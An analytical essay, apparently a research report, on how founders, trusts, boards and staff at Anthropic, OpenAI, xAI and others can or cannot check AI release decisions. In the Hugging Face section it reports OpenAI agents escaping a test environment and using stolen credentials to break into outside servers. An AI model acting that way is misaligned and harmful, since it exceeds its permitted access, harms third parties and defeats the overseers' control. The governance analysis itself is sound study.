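Seven founders own the special share, and any four of them can decide how to cast its votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). They are Dario Amodei (the chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (the president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders, which is when outside investors have the most influence.

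Money and control are also separate. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. That implies roughly 17 billion shares in total, of which the seven founders together own about a tenth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding. Neither giving shares away nor issuing new ones reduces the 50.1%.

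The founders lose their 50.1% of the votes once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their company for 90 days. A majority of the remaining members decides how to cast those votes, so two people could apparently control them just before that point. Once the founders' share ends, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust's share has no expiry date.

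This fits Weber's idea of routinization, but the timing is unusual. Anthropic's founders wrote their succession rules at the height of their power, whereas President Reagan signed the order that preserved Rickover's system the day after Rickover retired. The selection of trustees also matches two of the ways Weber listed for finding a successor. The founders helped select the first trustees, much as a leader names an heir, and the trustees now elect their own successors, as a leader's staff might.

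The plan also follows Weber's observation that rules tend to bind successors more tightly than the founder. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, that the founders will largely run the company while their share lasts, and that the trust will run it once enough of them have left. So a future chief executive whom nobody reveres would face a stronger trust than Dario Amodei does.

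Anthropic's founders have gained formal power as the company matured. Before 2026 they had no extra votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the new supervoting share was meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. This could help safety, because a founder who wants to delay a profitable model would no longer need to fear an investor revolt, but it would also protect a founder who wants to release one too early.

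### How independent are the trustees?

Trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, which removes one common reason to let a risky release go ahead. Four of the five seats are filled. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other members are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. All four have reputations and careers elsewhere, so they can risk displeasing Anthropic, rather like Weber's officials with private means.

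The trustees' appointment is less independent. The founders helped select the trust's first members, Stokel-Walker reports, and the trust may one day have to oppose those founders. Terms last one year, so trustees could remove a troublesome colleague by declining to re-elect him or her. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five such people was "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

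Another doubt is whether the trustees know enough about AI safety. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, noticed that the trust's early AI safety specialists had left and that their replacements knew more about foreign policy and economics than about keeping control of AI systems. He was writing before Stubbs joined, and he added that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning of human extinction from AI. Mowshowitz likewise thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The research on high-reliability organizations suggests that authority should go to whoever understands the problem best. Trustees can replace a director without knowing how to train a model, but they would depend on someone else to tell them that a release was dangerous.

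The trust's record in 2026 is more troubling than its design. On 14 April Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. That majority ended after 38 days, when one of them, Jay Kreps, announced on 22 May that he had stepped down, leaving three directors from the trust and three others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found the seat still empty on 7 October. Under the company's charter at that time, the chief executive could break a tied vote if he sat on the board and had no conflict of interest. For more than four months, therefore, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the directors the trust had not chosen could outvote those it had.

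The trustees had the legal power to restore their majority but did not use it while the company was rewriting the rules on who would control it. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the difficulty of recruiting a director just before a very large share offering. Nobody has shown that Anthropic obstructed an appointment.

In June, before the terms of the offering were public, Fried praised a provision that let a large majority of investors abolish the trust and remove the directors it had appointed, because he thought the threat would keep trustees from going too far. For safety, this is a serious weakness, because the trust exists partly to resist investors when they want something dangerous. An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that the agreement behind the trust could leave it powerless in practice, even if nobody intended that.

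The offering changed who can overrule the trustees. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can now do so together, with the employees receiving a class of shares that votes only on limited matters. The threat Fried described has thus passed from the investors to the people the trust is supposed to watch. Employees might defend the trust against a reckless founder, or they might side with the founder, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023. At Anthropic, they could vote as well as threaten to resign.

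Stokel-Walker notes that changing the structure is still difficult and needs the agreement of several parties. If the trust's share ever passed to someone indifferent to the mission, the directors would still have to respect the company's public benefit purpose. This is a real but loose safeguard, because a director could sincerely believe that releasing a powerful model quickly was good for humanity.

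### Founders, followings and votes

Altman co-founded OpenAI and has a personal following there, but he lacks the votes that make Zuckerberg almost impossible to remove. His board can legally dismiss him quickly, as it did in 2023. Gioino reports that nearly all of the 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Control through loyalty is less certain than control through shares because it lasts only while people believe in the leader, but it is also harder to write a rule against.

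Zuckerberg's legal control of Meta does not depend on whether its employees admire him. His hold on the company is like that of the capitalist entrepreneur whom Weber compared to a monarch. Musk has founder status, votes and a large public following. But his online fans do not work for him, and only the conduct of SpaceXAI's staff could show whether they defer to his judgement or to his power to dismiss them.

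At Google DeepMind, the three attributes belong to different people. Hassabis is a founder with a considerable reputation among scientists, but he lacks voting control, which Page and Brin hold without having executive posts. Pichai manages the whole company but is neither a founder nor a major voting shareholder.

Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is often called a co-founder, according to the company's prospectus, but he has no part in the special share. The company told Dina (2026), for *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, that it was still fair to call him a co-founder. Dario Amodei has one of the seven votes on how to use the share, so he cannot control it alone.

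Anthropic justifies the founders' votes by saying it considers the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In Weber's terms, this justification is charismatic, and the founders' share expires when they go. The trust's authority is procedural, so Shah's successor will have the same authority as Shah.

Because of these differences, a safety check would fail at a different point in each lab. Meta's board could vote unanimously to remove Zuckerberg, but he could then replace the directors. OpenAI's directors could vote to remove their chief executive, but the staff could then quit. At Anthropic, a chief executive who wanted to release a dangerous model would need the board to go along with it. A majority chosen by the trust could refuse, but only if all the trust's seats were filled and someone had told the directors about the danger in time.

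### Who decides on an ordinary Tuesday?

Most releases involve no dispute over who has authority. A team finishes a model, others test it, and someone approves a date. Anthropic's prospectus explains little about this process. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees advise and choose directors, who oversee the executives who make release decisions.

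The 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gave the final decision to the chief executive and a designated safety officer. But the company can revise the policy, and the officer is an employee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, though it may be able to examine a release without having the right to forbid it. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

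Some of the relevant terms were private when investors first looked at Anthropic. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described a trust that could block important decisions under undisclosed provisions. The charter entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This notice gives the trustees a chance to act through their directors, but such transfers are much rarer than model launches.

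At OpenAI the power to halt a release is explicit, but its use is hard to observe. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge how well such a company is governed because the law requires it to publish so little. If a committee with this power has never halted a release, it may have found every model safe, persuaded the company to fix problems quietly, or received the test results too late to object.

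A focus on release can also obscure earlier choices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides its precautions between research, internal use and external use. The committee's authority over safety procedures might extend to internal use, but halting a public launch would not by itself stop that use.

Somebody has to decide how dangerous a model is before it launches. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that, after further tests, it had rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The rating meant Astra needed stronger safeguards. If the assessors had rated it one level lower, Altman would have faced an easier decision, and the safety committee might have had no disagreement to hear about.

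## What happened at OpenAI when people tried to check its leaders?

On 17 November 2023, four OpenAI directors used the board's strongest power over a chief executive and dismissed Sam Altman. Within five days he was back, and three of the four had left the board. Since then, employees and outsiders have clashed with the company's leaders several times, most publicly in the second half of 2026. The 2023 crisis is the best documented of these episodes because people involved testified about it under oath at the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The evidence about the later episodes is mostly what each side has said.

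### What the directors said

The board explained Altman's dismissal badly at first. In a statement two days later, partly reproduced by thevergetoday.pages.dev, the directors wrote that his "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but they gave few details. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, testified that he could not get clear answers from them. Courthouse News reported that he called the episode "amateur city".

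The former director Helen Toner testified in court that the board had dismissed Altman over a pattern of behaviour rather than a single event, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). The pattern concerned his honesty and "his resistance of board oversight". One starting point was a conversation in which Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, confided his own worries. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

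Tasha McCauley, another former director, had joined in 2018 believing that OpenAI's non-profit structure could resist pressure from investors. But the structure worked only if management kept the board informed. By 2023, she testified, the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

This testimony describes two of the five signs of resistance. If Altman misled the directors, he withheld information from a body that was supposed to check him. McCauley also accused him of misleading colleagues about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model launched in November 2023, needed an internal safety review, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released the model without that review. If he did, he clearly bypassed a reviewer. David Schizer, a law professor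 whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert on non-profits, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was assuming that the lawyers' account was true, and the court never decided whether it was.

Another skipped review had less to do with Altman. Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft had put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, NeuronFeed reports. Microsoft was a business partner and probably didn't go ahead out of devotion to OpenAI's chief executive.

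### Why 750 people signed

After the dismissal, more than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft. This looks like a clear case of charismatic authority. McCauley testified that the directors had also heard, only secondhand, that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, were phoning employees to tell them of "an evil coup". Her testimony adds to the impression of charismatic authority, because the board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive, and calling the dismissal a coup treats the office as belonging to Altman.

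Two of the people who signed have since testified that they feared for the company's survival, and neither described devotion to Altman. Campbell said she wanted him back only because she feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about AI safety. Sutskever, who had written the memo that accused Altman of lying, said he was trying to save the company from destruction.

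Two signatories are too few to represent 750, and both were looking back after Altman's reputation had suffered. But their reasoning would apply to many of their colleagues. The letter worked rather like a bank run, in which even depositors who think the bank is sound withdraw their money because others are doing so. Each signature made OpenAI more likely to collapse unless Altman returned, which gave other employees more reason to sign, whatever they thought of him. The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence of how many employees admired him.

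Weber tested a formal power by asking what happens after the people meant to check a leader refuse him. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the staff threatened to leave and the directors agreed to reinstate him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all lost their board seats, which resembles the dismissal of critics, but they left as part of a settlement, and Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted to dismiss Altman, stayed.

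### Altman's answer and the verdict

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in its relationship with Altman and a loss of trust, not over product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale judged that the directors were entitled to remove Altman but that his conduct did not require it.

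That is closer to the former directors' account than it first appears, because Toner also said that ChatGPT's safety had not been their main concern. The remaining dispute is whether a board's distrust of its chief executive is itself a safety matter. At most companies it would not be, but OpenAI's directors had to hold the company to a mission of developing AI safely. A chief executive who withheld information from them would therefore have disabled a safety check, even if every product he released was harmless.

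Under cross-examination, Altman agreed that there had been "a breakdown of trust between me and the board", according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse, but he said he had not been trying to deceive the directors and felt bad about the misunderstandings. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. His evidence is useful for the later period, but he joined the board in August 2024 and so has no first-hand knowledge of what Altman told the previous board.

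On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI after deliberating for less than two hours. Musk had accused the company, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. The jurors decided that he had missed the legal time limits of two to three years. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that any such trust ended in September 2020, when Musk stopped contributing, and he did not file this suit until 2024. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the verdict was about time limits, it did not resolve the conflicting testimony about whether Altman lied to his directors.

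### Musk and the jackass

Musk presented himself at the trial as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, but some of the evidence was about how he had treated a critic. In February 2018 he told the staff he was leaving to pursue elsewhere artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most tasks. Josh Achiam, a researcher, objected in front of everyone that racing to build it would be unsafe. Musk "snapped and called me a jackass", Achiam testified. Brockman recalled Musk saying at the same meeting that he would not work on safety, because catching up with competitors mattered most.

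Both witnesses work for the company Musk was suing. Achiam's stake in it is worth more than $50 million, and Musk's lawyer put Brockman's potential stake at over $30 billion. If they are right about the meeting, Musk insulted an objector but did not resist a check in any of the five ways, since he was already leaving and Achiam kept his job. The insult did not silence anyone either. At the next meeting Achiam received a golden trophy shaped like a jackass, inscribed with a message never to stop being one "for safety". It came from Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic.

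Musk's co-founders had also refused him the control he wanted over a planned for-profit company. According to Altman, they asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, and he replied that perhaps it should pass to his children. Weber described inheritance as one of the ways charismatic authority passes to a successor. Refusing Musk was hard because he had a lot to offer. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes a private journal in which Brockman asked whether the founders really wanted to be the people who brought Musk "to control of the AGI", and then listed his fame and resources as points in his favor.

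### The safety teams after the crisis

Campbell told the court that she had worried about the directors who joined after Altman's return because they lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. In 2024 OpenAI closed two teams concerned with long-term dangers: the Superalignment team, which studied how to keep very capable AI under human control, and Campbell's own AGI Readiness team. Their members could apply for other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the same work, so she left.

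The closures only partly fit the sign of an abolished unit. Both teams looked for dangers but did not decide on releases, so OpenAI lost some of its ability to notice problems but no power to stop anything. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in the same period, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish work on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. He also said that his concerns about the culture began before November 2023, so the crisis may have sped up a change that was already under way.

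In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", KFGO reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Records from before she objected could show which account is right, but nobody has published any.

### Hugging Face and the Preparedness team

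In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and looked there for information they needed for their task. OpenAI then invited outside scrutiny by asking METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

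OpenAI was slow to tell people what had happened. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), points out that OpenAI disclosed the break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. News followed of other attacks, on a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and the websites of US government agencies. OpenAI had kept at least one of these quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Koch, Turner and Scorah campaign for whistleblowers and are not neutral, but Altman conceded the delay when he said that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked". Companies often hold back news of a security breach while they repair the damage, which would be an innocent reason for some of the delay. That reason gets weaker with every week, and it does not explain a complaint the article quotes from a member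 of Congress, that OpenAI was refusing to tell legislators about other incidents when they asked.

Weeks after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reorganized the group that assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and had described the change as streamlining before going public. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the story and then added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

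The two accounts differ more over what to call the change than over the facts. Both describe senior staff dividing the work by subject, and nobody appears to have lost a job. That looks more like merging a unit than abolishing it, although nobody outside OpenAI knows what happened to the budget.

Constantin worries that no single team now sees the whole picture. This is a real drawback, since an agent that escapes its test environment and then steals credentials is a problem for more than one specialist. NASA mishandled Columbia because of a similar gap between groups that each had some of the information. However, OpenAI's specialists all report to one person, Jain, while NASA's engineers had no such shared manager. On this evidence, the reorganization looks like ordinary management, though a more cautious company would have left the team alone at that time.

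### A model held back

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The decision is more convincing because OpenAI held its developer conference the next day, when a new model would have been most welcome.

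This is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. Somebody applied a standard to a finished product, the product failed and the company accepted a delay. But the announcement described the delay as the company's own choice, so it does not show that anyone could have forced its leaders to wait. If the safety committee had insisted on the delay over Altman's objection, that would show that a check can bind him. If Altman or his deputy made the decision on the advice of staff, it shows that he was willing to listen this time, when the public was watching closely and OpenAI's agents had repeatedly embarrassed the company over the summer.

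### Three dismissals

Within days of that announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. A week later the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committees that oversee safety at the company. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and Koch also reported the account each researcher had given of what OpenAI told them.

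| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still taking shape |
| Balesni | Seeking commitments across companies to keep AI systems' reasoning readable | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | Directors and executives knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
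| Wang | Co-leading a programme on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe | Access to an executive's email | She had it for recruiting, IT failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported opening a sensitive message within minutes |

OpenAI gave a different account, saying an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. *OpenAI Says Three Fired Safety Researchers Got The Boot* (Welborn, 2026) includes a further statement that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers described in their letter. The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. It has not said publicly what the violations were.

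The researchers' letter and OpenAI's statements can both be partly true. A company may have a clear general rule against sharing confidential material but no settled rule about what an investigator from METR may see. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time". If so, an employee who had to keep an outside evaluator informed could easily have broken the general rule while doing what his managers had asked. The three researchers may also have left something out. They denied being the source of an article in The Information about models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor, and they mentioned a rumour about a shared board memo that nobody had raised with them.

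This is an odd example of a possible dismissal of critics because, unlike David Lochridge at OceanGate, none of the three had become known for a particular warning that the company ignored. Korbak and Balesni connected OpenAI with outsiders who could check it, and they say their managers objected to those connections. If so, dismissing them was a way to limit what a checker learns, which is closer to withholding information. Wang's case does not fit this pattern unless the reason she was given, her email access, was a pretext. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that all three believe the reasons they were given were pretexts.

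Korbak said that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI said in its public statement that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". Stockton Rush had similarly asked Lochridge for confidence in senior management. Unlike Rush, OpenAI also appealed to written policies and an investigation. There is no evidence that Altman ordered the dismissals. On 12 September he had said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed the man who dealt with one of those evaluators.

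The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. That has not happened, since METR was among the outside assessors that the company agreed to admit in November. The researchers also feared that their former colleagues would be afraid to speak, which is harder to check because people who are afraid are unlikely to say so. Even if OpenAI was right about every violation, the dismissals could have had that effect unless the company explained what was allowed.

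### Devotion, shares or management?

Charisma explains little of this record. The three researchers wrote with devotion to OpenAI's mission, and they appealed to it against the managers who had dismissed them. They ended their letter by saying that OpenAI "is nothing without its people", a slogan employees had posted in November 2023 in support of Altman. They also mentioned that 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. A workforce in awe of its leader would be less likely to produce the letter or the petition.

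Money explains the 2023 revolt better than devotion to Altman does. Nadella testified that Microsoft had expected to pay nearly $25 billion to take on Altman, his leadership team and many of OpenAI's employees while matching their pay and shares, The American Bazaar reported. Spread over all 770 employees, that would average about $32 million each. Staff who stayed at a collapsing OpenAI stood to lose most of this wealth, while those who left with Altman might have kept it. Employees therefore had a financial reason to sign the staff letter, whatever they thought of him.

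The offer also shows how an investor without a vote on the board could help to defeat it. Threats to resign are usually weak because employees need another job, and Microsoft had promised OpenAI's staff jobs. Nadella said he wanted to reassure customers and to stop Altman and Brockman from starting or joining a rival company. Toner testified that relationships with investors had made the board's problems with Altman worse. Microsoft could help defeat the board without opposing safety checks, as long as it cared more about keeping the team together than about why the directors had acted.

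Musk's departure from OpenAI in 2018 offers a rough comparison with the weekend when nearly the whole company sided with Altman. Musk was far more famous than Altman, and he told the staff that he saw no hope for the organization without him, but he left almost alone. Nobody organized a mass resignation. One researcher argued with him in public, and Brockman remembered feeling mostly relief. OpenAI was still purely a non-profit, so its employees had no shares to lose, and no company had offered to hire them all, as Microsoft later did. The cases also differ because Musk left by choice and had never run the laboratory from day to day. Even so, the contrast suggests that employees' support for Altman depended partly on their shares.

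The episodes of 2026 differ because no one had to rally the staff. Managers under any chief executive can routinely reorganize a team or dismiss employees. Pressure to prepare for a sale of shares could explain the reorganization, and a real breach of confidentiality could explain the dismissals. OpenAI dismissed at least four safety staff in 2026, but that doesn't establish a pattern, because a company with several thousand employees dismisses people for many reasons and nobody has published the dismissal rate for staff who do not work on safety.

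The case of the three researchers would be the easiest to resolve. OpenAI says it has completed an investigation, so it presumably has a file with dates. Kolter's committee could read that file without making private details public and check whether the company had recorded any violation before the researchers' contacts with outsiders became inconvenient.

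## Do the labs' safety records track the power of their founders?

OpenAI is the only one of the five American labs whose founders have neither special votes nor a dominant shareholding, so its record cannot show how such power affects safety. Comparing it with other labs helps a little, but the broadest comparison available covers only nine companies, too few to establish a correlation. Founder-controlled labs now rank at both the top and the bottom of it. The labs' conduct suggests that competition pushed several of them to weaken the same promise, regardless of who controlled the votes, but competition does not explain why some labs have much worse safety records than others.

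### What the grades measure

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The summer edition uses 37 indicators in six domains, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Staff gathered company documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside reviewers, most of them academics, then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best. They used absolute standards, but each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades, and no company scored above C+ overall.

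The Index measures published practice more than outcomes. One domain covers current harms, including benchmark scores and known incidents, but most of the evidence is what companies choose to disclose. The institute admits it cannot verify their statements, often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and may undervalue safety culture. A lab that tested its models thoroughly but published nothing would score badly. Five of the nine companies answered the survey, but xAI, now SpaceXAI, did not, though it had answered before.

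Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. These concerns probably lower every grade, but they may lower some more than others. Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the method penalizes models like its own, which customers can download and fit with their own safety controls.

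The governance grade is the most relevant to founders, but it is partly circular. One of its four indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, and the other three concern whistleblowing. A founder-controlled company with no independent body therefore loses marks for its structure, regardless of how it behaves.

| Lab | Founders' control of votes | Governance grade | Overall grade |
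|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probably none in June; half of the general vote since the share offering | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | None | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, through Alphabet | C- | C |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Musk | F | F |

Anthropic's place in this table depends on the date, because its founders' special share appeared in its autumn prospectus, after the reviewers had finished. In June, Anthropic counted as one of two labs without founder control, and those two had better governance grades than the three with it. This could easily be luck, though it fits the suspicion about founders. Five labs make ten possible pairs, so a random ordering would put these two on top one time in ten. Anthropic now counts as founder-controlled, and if it kept its B, founder-controlled labs would be both first and last.

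Adding the other four companies does not solve the problem. If nine unrelated companies showed a correlation of 0.5 between founder control and poor grades, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.25 to 0.87, so the true relationship could be strong, absent or slightly reversed. These nine are also not independent of one another, because three are Chinese, and the Future of Life Institute notes that China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers. Those three and Mistral have published no safety framework. Their low grades may be due more to what companies in their countries usually publish than to who owns the shares.

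Changes within a company are more informative. Since the previous edition in December 2025, Meta's grade has risen, moving it from sixth place to fourth, and xAI's has fallen, moving it from fourth to seventh, while Zuckerberg's and Musk's power over the companies has not changed. The reviewers linked Meta's new attitude to risk to a leadership reshuffle, and the unanswered survey may have contributed to xAI's fall.

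### Devin Kim's lawsuit

xAI also faces the most direct accusation that a lab dismissed a safety critic. On 9 June 2026 Devin Kim, an engineer who had joined in 2024 and risen to a leadership post, sued xAI and SpaceX in California. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, sets out his claims. Kim says he repeatedly warned that the company's neglect of safety in its chatbot, Grok, would lead it to break the law, with consequences ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. His supervisor Jimmy Ba, one of xAI's co-founders, allegedly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on AI safety.

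The timing is consistent with the company dismissing him for his criticism, though records from before he objected could still show an innocent reason. The company has offered little to counter his account, and neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately responded to Reuters. In October, New York's city council held hearings on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public': NYC Council subpoenas SpaceXAI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had agreed to testify. SpaceXAI missed the first hearing and attended a second on 16 October under threat of further legal action.

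The company's witness at the hearing was Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a government-affairs manager. She said under oath that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and his allegations, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that Julie Menin, the council's speaker, told reporters she believed the witness was lying. A government-affairs manager may not know why an engineer lost his job, but the company had chosen her to answer for it four months after the lawsuit made the news. The council was also dissatisfied with the other labs. *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (The Riverdale Press, 2026) quotes the chair of its technology committee complaining that AI companies could not answer basic questions about guardrails and whistleblower protection.

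Kim has a stake in the dispute, since he is seeking damages and now runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. He alleges in his complaint that Musk expected xAI to test its models properly and that Ba flouted Musk's instructions. Kim also told the council that his boss had called work on AI safety useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. If this is right, Musk, who held the votes, had asked for a safety check, and Ba, a founder who did not, ignored the request. Kim's presentation might then have bypassed Ba and brought the warning to people who wanted to hear it.

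Other former employees do blame Musk. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* relays what two of them told The Verge. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk had deliberately pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship. Both spoke anonymously after leaving, so their account is harder to test than Kim's. Both accounts could be true, because a leader can want tests for weapons risks and still dislike limits on what a chatbot may say. Kim testified that only three of the company's 200 technical employees worked on safety training while he was there. If he is right, Musk had the power to change that number regardless of what Ba thought of the work.

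By early 2026 half of xAI's founders had left. Musk said the company had parted with some people to "improve speed of execution", while former employees said colleagues had become disillusioned with its sexual content and lack of safety standards. Whatever the cause, the departures left fewer senior people who could object, as at OceanGate.

Musk defended xAI's lack of a safety department by saying that safety was everyone's job at his companies, and that neither Tesla nor SpaceX had a safety team. Naval Reactors had no separate safety office for much the same reason, but each technical manager there had to agree to critical decisions affecting his part of the plant. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI's safety framework named nobody with authority to decide on a release, and had no procedure for how breaching a danger threshold would affect that decision. If nobody has the authority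 to delay a launch, a worried engineer can only try to persuade his boss.

SpaceX is also a doubtful example. In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries there, including amputations and one death. Some employees blamed a lax safety culture and Musk's belief that the company was on an urgent quest to create a refuge in space. SpaceX has defended its safety record and says it trains workers extensively. If those employees were right, people at SpaceX saw caution as delay because of the company's mission, which is closer to what Weber meant by charisma than anything in Kim's complaint.

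Grok's public record is poor too. Musk launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that rival labs usually publish (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). There was also a global uproar after people used Grok to digitally undress others (Bloomberg, 2026, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*). These failures show that safety checks were weak or perhaps absent, but not that anyone overruled one, so Kim's case matters more for the question about founders.

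### Anthropic holds back a model and loosens a rule

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Mythos Preview, to the public. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model found thousands, across nearly every major operating system and browser, and some runs cost less than $50. Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations, which could use the model to secure their own software.

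Anthropic showed real restraint by giving up the income from a public launch, though it may have gained prestige and grateful customers. But nothing public suggests that the board or the trust had to insist on it. Here, as in OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, the leaders were willing to wait, so neither case shows whether anyone could have forced them to.

The US government ordered the next stop. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, and within days the Commerce Department told the company to suspend it, citing national security. Founders cannot use their votes to overrule such an order. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model.

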